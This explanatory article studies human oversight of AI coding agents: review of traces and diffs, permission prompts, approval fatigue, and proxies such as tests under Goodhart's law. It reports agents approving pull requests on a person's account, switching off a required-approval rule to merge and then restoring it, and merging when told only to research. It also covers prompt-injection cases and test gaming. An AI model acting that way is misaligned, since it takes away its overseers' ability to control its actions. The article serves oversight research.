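# Human review of long agent trajectories and large diffs as a scalable oversight problem

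## Coding agents and the three points where people review them

An AI coding agent is software that carries out programming tasks for a person. It combines a large language model, the kind of AI that runs chatbots, with an ordinary program that lets the model open files, run commands and change code. Anthropic's Claude Code is one of the best-known examples. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites two surveys of developers' use of agents. In 2025, 31% of developers reported using them, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

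An agent works in a loop that starts with a person's request, such as "find out why some customers pay twice, and fix it". The model proposes a step, the surrounding program executes it, and the result (the contents of a file, the output of a command, an error message) goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. Over a long task, the agent will search the code, read the files that look relevant, run the program to reproduce the fault, edit, test, read the failures and edit again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that in a typical session people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it).

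An agent's **trajectory** is the full sequence of its messages, commands, file edits and their results. The **trace** is the record of the trajectory that a person can read afterwards, in full or as a summary. A trace may leave things out or disappear. Claude Code, for instance, deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days.

### From finished work to merged code

Programmers keep a project's code, including every past version, in a repository. When an agent finishes, the lines it has added and removed make up a **diff**. The agent or its user then opens a **pull request**, a proposal to add the diff to the shared codebase. Colleagues can comment on, approve or refuse the proposal on its page. Accepting it is called **merging**, and everyone else's work then builds on the new code.

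Automated checks run on the change before or during human review. **Automated tests** are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the output with the expected output. Each comparison is called an assertion. **Continuous integration**, or CI, is a service that runs the tests and other checks on every proposed change. Many teams set up their hosting platform to block a merge until the required checks pass and someone other than the author approves.

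*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) follows one pull request through these stages at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. The pull request was close to the median for its kind. An engineer's account opened it with 922 changed lines, and all four of its change commits (saved batches of edits) carried markers of agent authorship. The required check passed. A script then brought the change up to date with the main codebase, an account approved that final version, the check passed again, and the lead's account merged the change about 40 seconds later. GitHub, the hosting platform, recorded the author, the approving account, the approved version, the check result and the time, but not who had decided to approve or whether anyone had read the 922 lines.

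### What each review point can catch

A person can step in before an action happens, after the run has ended, or when the code is about to merge.

People approve actions through **permission prompts**, where the agent pauses and asks a person to allow one step. This is the only check that comes before the action takes effect. A person at the prompt can stop a command that would delete a customer database, while someone who reads the trace or the diff later can only find out that the data is gone. But a prompt covers only one step and little of its context, so a reviewer can approve forty reasonable edits that add up to a bad design. A reviewer may also approve a command that looks routine without knowing that it came from hostile instructions in a web page or file the agent read.

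Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review carefully at one point often do not at another. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The developers reported their own behavior, and the researchers did not design the sample to be representative, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The difference between how the same person reviews code and actions is harder to attribute to sampling.

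Auditing the trace shows how the agent got to its result, including the steps that never triggered a prompt. Manji's study found agent actions that were visible only in the transcripts and not in any diff. GitHub recorded that the lead's account had approved 86 pull requests by colleagues in the last weeks of the study, and the transcripts showed that an agent session had submitted every approval. They also showed agents switching off the rule that required an approval, merging a change, and switching the rule back on. In another session, an agent merged code although it had been told only to do research. However, Manji could establish which session issued a command but not whether a person had decided on it, and by the time anyone reads a trace, the actions in it have already had their effects.

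Reviewing the diff checks the code that remains when the agent has finished. Suppose an agent rounds a price in the wrong direction. When it asked for permission to edit the billing file, the request looked sensible to the reviewer. In the trace, the faulty line is one of hundreds of steps, many of them undone by later edits. The diff leaves out the undone edits and shows the code that will run for customers. It also leaves out everything the agent did besides changing the code.

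### An invented case: the billing bug

In an invented example with round numbers, a company's software sometimes charges customers twice when a payment times out. An engineer hands the bug to a coding agent, which works for 400 steps, stops for 40 permission prompts and opens a pull request with a 1,200-line diff.

Suppose one of the 40 commands uploads a log file to an outside debugging site, and the log contains the secret key to the company's payment provider. The engineer can refuse the command at the prompt. If the engineer allows it, someone who audits the trace can still find the upload and replace the key, perhaps before anyone misuses it. Someone who reads only the diff cannot see the upload, because uploading a file changes no code.

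If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour (real speeds depend on the code and the size of the change), the diff takes three hours to review. One such run a day is manageable, but ten would require 30 hours of reading, not counting the traces. They would also produce 400 permission prompts, or one every 72 seconds of an eight-hour day.

Ten runs a day is plausible. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in December 2025 that he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days, or almost nine a day, and that the agent had written every line (quoted in Willison, 2025). His pull requests averaged about 300 lines added or removed, compared with 1,200 in the invented example. Reading all 78,000 lines at the assumed speed would still take six and a half hours a day, including weekends.

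### How much agents produced in 2026

The largest reported volumes come from Anthropic, which sells coding agents and uses them heavily, so it is an extreme case. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that daily merges into Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. GitLab makes source-control software and works with the Anthropic team involved. Anthropic itself reports more than tenfold growth. Spending five minutes reviewing each of 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people.

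Output per engineer is perhaps the more relevant figure, since engineers would do the reading. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic reported in its filing for a stock-market listing that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions in September.

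Machine checking can grow along with this. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* quotes the company's engineers as saying that its CI makes around 25 million fresh copies of the code a day. By contrast, the engineers now review the intent of each change and no longer read the code line by line, according to a summary of their account in a Japanese trade report, @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*. Much of Anthropic's automated testing now runs after the merge and before the software reaches users, so the merge is a weaker check than it used to be.

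People can still approve every change at high volume if each approval can be quick. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks to make claude.ai faster. People approved every one, and at one point more than 150 threads of agent work were open at once. The team said that no change caused an incident for customers or had to be reverted, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). It's hard to know how much of this good record to credit to the approvals, because the team also put risky changes behind nearly 200 feature flags (switches that turn new code off without a new release) and tried the riskiest on employees first.

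Smaller organisations see a similar pattern. Bashi AI has three engineers, and in the last 2.7 weeks of Manji's study they merged 344 pull requests, around 18 a day. Counts of agent-written code are probably too low. At the software company Honeycomb, one of the heaviest users of Claude Code had no commits marked as AI-assisted because that person had turned the marker off.

### The Bun port

The most extreme single diff with a detailed public account is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, Sumner himself, directed the port. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work. The original code had 535,496 lines, excluding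 comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and 11 days after the start Sumner merged a diff that added 1,009,272 lines. Reading those lines at the billing case's rate of 400 an hour would take about 2,500 hours, compared with the 264 hours in 11 days.

Sumner asks in the post how anyone reviews such a change. He relied on several things, but his answer does not include a person reading the whole change.

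The main one was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, a different language from both the old program and the new one, so the same tests could run against either. The suite made more than a million assertions on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives counts. CI ran it on six platforms, and he merged only after it had passed on all six, with no tests skipped or deleted.

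Before that, other copies of Claude had reviewed the code as it came in, with at least two reviewers for every copy that wrote code. The reviewers saw the diff but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that handed a piece of memory to another component for later use and then released it too early, so the program would have released it twice. The faulty version compiled without errors.

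Sumner himself focused mostly on the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. During the run he read the agents' outputs to look for problems, and when he found one he had Claude change the instructions that produced the code instead of patching the code by hand. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running, since a suite that silently skips its tests also reports success, and he tried several commands on his own machine.

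The port has held up fairly well. According to Sumner, Claude Code has used it since a release on June 17, and Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any public release inside an installed copy of Claude Code. Sumner also lists 19 known bugs that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a check. Zig runs such a check in every build of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs only in the version that developers use for debugging, so the list was not updated in the version that users get. A human reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have missed the bug too.

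Bun was well suited to checking without reading the code, because the old program defined correct behaviour almost completely and the tests were older than the agents' code. The invented billing bug has neither advantage. The company's tests passed while customers were paying twice, so any test that shows whether the fix works has to be new, and the agent probably wrote it in the same 1,200 lines.

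## The 2016 account of costly evaluation and cheap substitutes

The company with the billing bug can get a good check of a fix by having an engineer spend three hours on the diff. It can't do that ten times a day, so most changes will go in on evidence that is quicker to get, such as passing tests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described this kind of situation years before coding agents came into use. One of its five research problems about accidents, or unintended harm from machine learning systems, is **scalable oversight**, where the designer knows what a good result is, or has a way to find out, but checking takes too much time or money to do often.

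The running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers want it to maximise something like the user's satisfaction after a few hours of inspecting the result in detail. Nobody can spend hours inspecting after every practice run, so training has to use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

These signals are right most of the time, but Amodei and colleagues argued that the gap between them and the full inspection worsens two other problems in the paper. One is side effects, or damage that the objective doesn't mention. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. The other is reward hacking, where the system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose, such as by covering a mess with something it can't see through. Someone who inspects for hours would find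 both the broken vase and the covered mess. A count of visible dirt would miss the vase and reward the robot for covering the mess.

In software, a careful review corresponds to the long inspection, and tests are the usual quick signal. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses the same vocabulary as the 2016 account, calling unit tests, which check small parts of a program, proxies for code correctness.

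The 2016 paper discusses speed separately, in relation to agents that learn by trying unfamiliar actions. One safeguard is to have a person check any action that might be unsafe. Amodei and colleagues noted that the agent may need to take too many such actions for this to be practical, or take them too fast for people to judge. The agent would therefore have to be good at telling risky actions from safe ones, and have something safe to do while it waited. A permission prompt is a version of this safeguard, and the engineer in the billing case, who gets one every 72 seconds, is already close to the limit the paper describes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything fails visibly.

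### Learning from a few good evaluations

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. One complete attempt at a task is an episode, and the agent normally sees its reward every time. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying **semi-supervised reinforcement learning**, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or steps, but the designers judge it by its reward on all of them. An agent that behaved well only when it could see the reward would get a poor overall score.

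The agent can see a random selection of rewards, or it can request the ones it would learn most from. Amodei and colleagues found the version with requests more interesting. A cleaning robot might ask about a phone left on the floor, which probably belongs to someone, rather than about another sweet wrapper. But choosing what to ask is hard. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied agents that lose a fixed amount from their score each time they look at a reward. To decide whether a look is worth the loss, an agent has to work out how the information would improve all its later choices. That calculation is intractable even when the agent only chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown rewards, so Krueger and colleagues used rules of thumb instead.

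An agent that ignored every episode without a visible reward would learn very slowly. To learn faster, it needs proxies that predict the reward, and it has to learn when they are valid. The robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" closely matches the detailed evaluation, and later that checking for visible dirt works nearly as well and takes even less effort. Whether a proxy is valid depends on the circumstances. Passing tests is better evidence that the Bun port is correct, given its older test suite, than that the billing fix is.

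Amodei and colleagues first suggested small experiments. An agent would learn to balance a pole while seeing the reward on only a random 10% of episodes, then learn Atari games from a handful of true rewards and the score on the screen. In one variant, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

They also expected that rare but reliable evaluation would discourage an agent from hiding its messes. A robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt can gain by sweeping dirt under the rug, but not if it is trying to satisfy the user's considered judgement on every episode, because hiding dirt doesn't improve the office. It would also no longer be able to use visible dirt to judge how well it is doing. The robot therefore has some reason to keep easily observed signals such as visible dirt accurate, and perhaps to be open about its work.

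This argument seems right if the inspector looks under the rug. If the inspector misses the dirt there, the rare evaluations reward hiding it, just as the substitute signal does.

Amodei and colleagues also mentioned two other approaches. In **distant supervision**, people give the system aggregate facts about its decisions, or rough hints about the right answers, instead of judging each decision. Their example is telling a language-processing system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. A software team could state that bug fixes should rarely change the database layout. Such hints require little human attention, but a single bad change can satisfy all of them.

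**Hierarchical reinforcement learning** divides the work among agents. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it rewards for completing their parts and which may delegate further. People then need to evaluate only the top-level agent, and only infrequently, while the sub-agents get frequent feedback from the agents that delegated to them. Amodei and colleagues noted in a footnote that the sub-agents might not serve the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level agent might not serve the human's. The copies of Claude that reviewed other copies' code in the Bun port loosely resemble this arrangement.

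### A true evaluation and a proxy

The 2016 account contains no equations for this problem, but a simple model captures most of it. For a finished piece of work x, let V(x) be 1 if a thorough reviewer would accept it and 0 otherwise. Let P(x) be 1 if it passes the cheap check. Each use of V costs c_V in reviewer time, each use of P costs c_P, and the reviewers have a total of B. If agents produce N pieces of work, all of them go through P and n of them also go through V, then

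N × c_P + n × c_V ≤ B.

In the billing case, c_V is three hours. If one engineer reviews for eight hours and the tests take almost no human time, n is at most two. That is 20% of the diffs if the agents produce ten a day, and 2% if they produce a hundred.

A team could also try to get around this constraint by spending less time on each review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states a similar constraint and cites evidence from patent offices. After promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. A three-hour review cut to ten minutes is probably better described as another proxy than as a faster V.

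Relying on P does more damage when someone selects strongly for it. Suppose an agent works on 200 bugs, half easy and half hard, and retries each one until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. Each attempt at an easy bug has a 60% chance of being right and passing, a 2% chance of being wrong but passing, and a 38% chance of being wrong and failing. For a hard bug, these chances are 1%, 4% and 95%. The tests are fairly good, since they reject about 95% of wrong attempts in both groups.

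| Attempts allowed per bug | Fixes accepted | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 6 | 9% |
| 10 | 140 | 105 | 35 | 25% |
| No limit | 200 | 117 | 83 | 42% |

The agent and the tests are the same in every row. Fixes for the easy bugs pass quickly and are mostly right. Attempts on the hard bugs keep failing until one passes, and four out of five of the fixes that pass are wrong. Removing the limit of ten attempts adds 60 accepted fixes, of which 48 are wrong. A manager who sees only P would watch the pass rate rise from 34% to 100%.

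Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for one task with independent attempts. If an attempt is both right and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s, then the chance of ending up with a right answer after up to k attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

As k grows, this approaches a/s and never exceeds it. For the hard bugs a/s is 1/5.

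Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling with real tests. They let language models retry problems from two standard collections of small programming problems until the original tests passed, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the solutions were correct. Weaker models had more wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong solution exceeded the benefit of a right one.

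Those models are now old and their error rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic. Stronger models don't remove the problem. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that wrong answers from more capable models are more likely to pass the tests, so a better agent may make fewer mistakes while the same tests catch a smaller share of them. The gap disappears only where the check can't accept a wrong answer, as when a proof checker verifies a mathematical proof.

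### Goodhart's law

In the table, wrong fixes pass by luck. Amodei and colleagues also discussed cases where the optimisation itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a designer might notice that a robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so reward it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain.

The 2016 account identified this as an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, to Strathern in 1997.

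Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, all of which have plausible versions in code review:

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for error. The retries in the table are a case of this, and no imperfect measure avoids it.
- *Extremal.* Strong selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. A test suite that catches typical human mistakes may work less well on code that an agent has revised fifty times to make it pass.
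- *Causal.* Someone changes the measure without changing the goal. Deleting a failing test raises the pass rate and fixes nothing.
- *Adversarial.* Another party with its own aims responds to the measure. An agent whose training rewarded passing tests may look for ways to pass them without doing the task.

How much harm follows depends on the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model (a model that scores answers roughly as people would) as the truth and trained other reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. As they optimised answers against a proxy, the true score first rose and then fell. This happened both when they trained on the proxy and when they only picked the highest-scoring of n answers. For picking among answers, the true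 score followed

R = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and selecting any harder makes the results worse.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not have produced the fall, because some fraction of every gain in the proxy would still have been a gain in the true score. With equal variance in the true score and the noise, that fraction would be half. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different shape or another of the four mechanisms was at work. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the law is only weak when errors are normally distributed, but that the highest proxy scores go with worse outcomes when very large errors are common enough compared with very good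 results. Software can produce such errors, for example when a change passes every test and then corrupts customer records.

A formal version of the broken vase appears in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which contains a proof that if the proxy covers only some of the things people care about and optimisation settles on a final state, everything left out ends up at its minimum. In the model, the agent keeps moving resources from what the proxy omits to what it includes. Real agents stop well before that, but the theorem is a reason to worry about qualities that tests rarely measure, such as whether the next engineer will be able to understand the code.

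### What the account assumes about the reviewer

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the reward the agent occasionally sees is correct by definition. That's reasonable when defining a research problem, but applying it to human evaluation means assuming that people evaluate accurately when asked, and that their accuracy doesn't depend on how often they're asked.

Some evidence already goes against the first assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

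Modest errors in human review can mean that many more cases need review. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether a company's agent is reliable enough to deploy, and the method assumes a stated level of accuracy for human review. Lowering the assumed accuracy from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

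Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, rejects the second assumption and models a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfect up to some number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until it reaches 20%. If the limit is 25, the engineer in the billing case would catch a dangerous command at the 40th prompt 70% of the time, and from the 65th prompt on only 20% of the time. Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 agent actions, using an automatic filter to decide which to send. Sending 64% of the actions for review let through 42% of the dangerous ones, and sending all of them let through 57%.

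If real reviewers behave like this, the budget inequality is too optimistic, because requesting more evaluations makes each one worse. But Turan assumed the decline rather than measured it, so the simulation can't show whether people tire in this way or how quickly. Older research may not settle the matter either. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates long-running agents, and researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions apply to autonomous actions.

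### When the reviewer lacks the skill

The user could find the cleaning robot's hidden mess in a few hours, so more time would solve that problem. "Scalable oversight" later came to cover a harder case too. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses the term for supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. A person reviewing such a system's work might still get the answer wrong with unlimited time.

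Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define scalable oversight by limited resources and bandwidth, which is closer to the 2016 sense. They regard mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, but they consider people's inability to judge difficult work, even with full information and plenty of time, a fundamental limit of training on human feedback. One of their examples comes from Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose evaluators had unlimited time to check model-written summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors.

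Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching, a way to study the problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers with help from the model but not from experts, and the researchers compare the results with expert judgement or known answers.

They tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which happen to separate lack of knowledge from lack of time. One set came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. On the exam questions, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the best automatic method scored 66%. On the story questions, participants scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, while the best automatic method scored 67%. Published estimates for experts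 were 90% on the exam questions and 93.5% on the story questions.

So even an unreliable assistant helped with both difficulties. The experiment was small, with four participants per task after the researchers excluded one from each group who had beaten the model unaided. Participants also sometimes accepted the model's false statements because they sounded plausible, and on the exam questions their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their accuracy.

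A large diff can present both difficulties. An engineer who knows the billing code may need only three hours to review 1,200 lines, while a newcomer might read them for a week and never learn that the payment provider automatically retries failed requests. Better choices about what to read would help the experienced engineer more than the newcomer.

### Training signals, merge gates and when the account applies

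Amodei and colleagues were writing mainly about training. A training signal makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so a flaw in the signal can affect everything the agent does afterwards. A gate, such as a required test run before a merge, only decides which finished changes get through, so a flaw there lets in individual bad changes.

But a gate can also be under heavy optimisation. A coding agent that runs the tests, reads the failures and edits until the tests pass is optimising against them within a single run, even if its training ended months ago. Mistakes at a gate can also affect the next model. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers build training data by keeping solutions that passed a check, so some of the training examples are wrong.

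Rare, thorough evaluations discourage an agent from hiding messes only if the agent learns from them. That happens in training, but not automatically at a review gate. If an engineer reviews two of the day's ten diffs and rejects one, the agent is no less likely to make the same mistake tomorrow unless someone adds the result to its training or instructions. Sumner added results to the agent's instructions during the Bun port.

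It would be easy to find the 2016 problem in every bad merge. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, had the opposite complaint about AI safety research, that few studies had compared its lists of problems with real deployments and disasters. A fair comparison needs conditions that a case can fail. A bad change that passed its checks counts as a recurrence of the predicted failure if:

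1. true evaluation was scarce, so nobody could review all such changes thoroughly;
2. a proxy took its place in deciding what to accept or reward;
3. something optimised against the proxy, such as training, repeated attempts or an agent editing until the check passed.

When a tired engineer approves a harmful command, the case meets the first condition and perhaps the second. If nothing had shaped the command to get approval, this is an ordinary lapse, and the remedy is fewer or better approval prompts. The Bun bug in which a list stopped updating is harder to classify. Nobody could read a million lines, so tests were used instead, and agents kept working until the tests passed. But the faulty line came from code that looks the same in both languages, and the tests may have missed it by chance.

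It's often impossible to tell from a single bug whether optimisation caused it. Human reviewers can learn more by varying the optimisation pressure, for example by allowing more attempts or training longer against the same tests, and thoroughly checking a sample of the changes that pass at each level. If the share of wrong changes rises with the pressure, as in the table, optimisation is causing at least part of the failure. If the share stays flat, the tests are just incomplete.

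## Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A permission prompt gives the person very little to read. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the agent is about to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The person can say yes, say yes and turn off prompts for commands that begin the same way, switch to a mode in which a model reviews actions instead, or say no. If the person adds a comment when refusing, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working.

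The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file specifies, so an edit to that file changes what the command does. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a routine build command in a project that depends on a malicious package. The package reads the user's private login key and changes the user's settings, but the prompt shows only the build command. Software filters that judge commands by their text have the same problem, which contributed to 52 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied.

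Sometimes the person approving a command needs to know about other people's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command fits the request, but there is reason to refuse it because the job might belong to someone else.

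The reason to refuse a request can also lie many steps before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look right.

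Hossain and colleagues tested whether fuller prompts help. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43% when the display added the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. People who used the fourth display, which linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, approved 24%, though the difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. Approval of safe requests also fell slightly, from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the fourth display.

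Better prompts take longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the best one. At those speeds, the engineer in the billing case, who gets 400 prompts a day, would spend just under two hours on conventional prompts or 3.7 hours on the better ones, and might still approve about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### How prompts disappear

When a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the program saves an **allow-rule** and runs matching commands in that repository without a prompt, in the current session and all later ones. One rule can cover every command that starts with the same words. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends.

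Users can also write broader rules by hand. A rule that allows Git, the program that manages the repository, lets the agent rewrite the project's history as well as view it. Someone who allows Python just to stop prompts about a harmless script also permits any other Python program the agent writes, including one that deletes files.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had, by June 2026, written a rule that lets at least some shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command. About 62% of users had chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns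 off nearly all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Not all of these settings are considered decisions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permissions. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference, and warned against tools that learn what to allow from past approvals. "Don't ask again" has a similar weakness, because one hurried answer becomes a standing permission.

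In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that the five commercial agents they examined in May and June 2026 tended either to interrupt users frequently or to rely on automatic review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance.

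In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, the default for Claude Code on most plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Users can still choose manual mode to approve actions themselves.

People could also set rules in plain language before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set a rule to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

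They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they answered about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action. But their rate of blocking the seven excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower. In 90% of the cases where an excessive action went through, the person had approved it at a prompt. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is evidence that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful with the ones that remain.

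### What the approval rate leaves out

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. If so, this is **approval fatigue**, a decline in attention to each request as requests accumulate. It can end in **rubber-stamping**, where people approve requests without checking them well enough to find a reason to refuse.

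That may well be happening, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. Suppose a fraction d of prompts are dangerous, a reviewer approves a fraction m of those (the **miss rate**), and the same reviewer refuses a fraction r of the safe ones. Then

approval rate = d × m + (1 − d) × (1 − r).

If 0.5% of prompts are dangerous and reviewers never refuse a safe one, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of prompts, and a reviewer who misses 86.4% of the dangerous ones approves about 99.9%. Of the billing engineer's 400 daily prompts, two of which would be dangerous, the first reviewer would approve 398 and the second would approve between 399 and 400 on average. That difference is too small to tell from a day's approval count which reviewer is catching the dangerous prompts.

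The 3% of prompts that people refuse are not much more informative. If 0.5% of prompts are dangerous, at least five-sixths of the refusals are of safe actions, which users may refuse because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. A person could refuse 3% of prompts for such reasons and still approve every dangerous one.

The 0.5% is an assumption. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure is only a rough guide, because many irreversible actions are harmless, such as an ordinary email to a customer, and some reversible ones do damage before anyone reverses them.

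It's also unclear why the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%. People may have become less careful, or the models may have proposed fewer actions that people object to. The growth of allow-rules also changes which prompts people see, although one might expect it to remove routine prompts and so lower the approval rate.

People do refuse other requests. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes an approach before it edits anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. Devin, another coding agent, has a similar checkpoint for the plan and a later one for the pull request, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

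Anthropic presents the contrast between 39% and 3% as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. This is probably right, but rejecting a plan is also more ordinary, and plans may contain more that people want to change. To reject a plan, the user selects "No, keep planning" and then explains what to change. A plan describes the approach in plain language, and the user is the best judge of whether it is the approach they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who step in when it is about to run a risky command.

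The rejection rate also doesn't show how many bad plans people miss. Even a good plan can lead to a bad action. For example, a plan for fixing the double charges probably wouldn't mention uploading a log file that contains the company's payment key.

### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

To measure the miss rate, researchers need to know which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour.

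Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%) and missed it in the other 86.4%. With a sample this large, random error is only about two percentage points either way.

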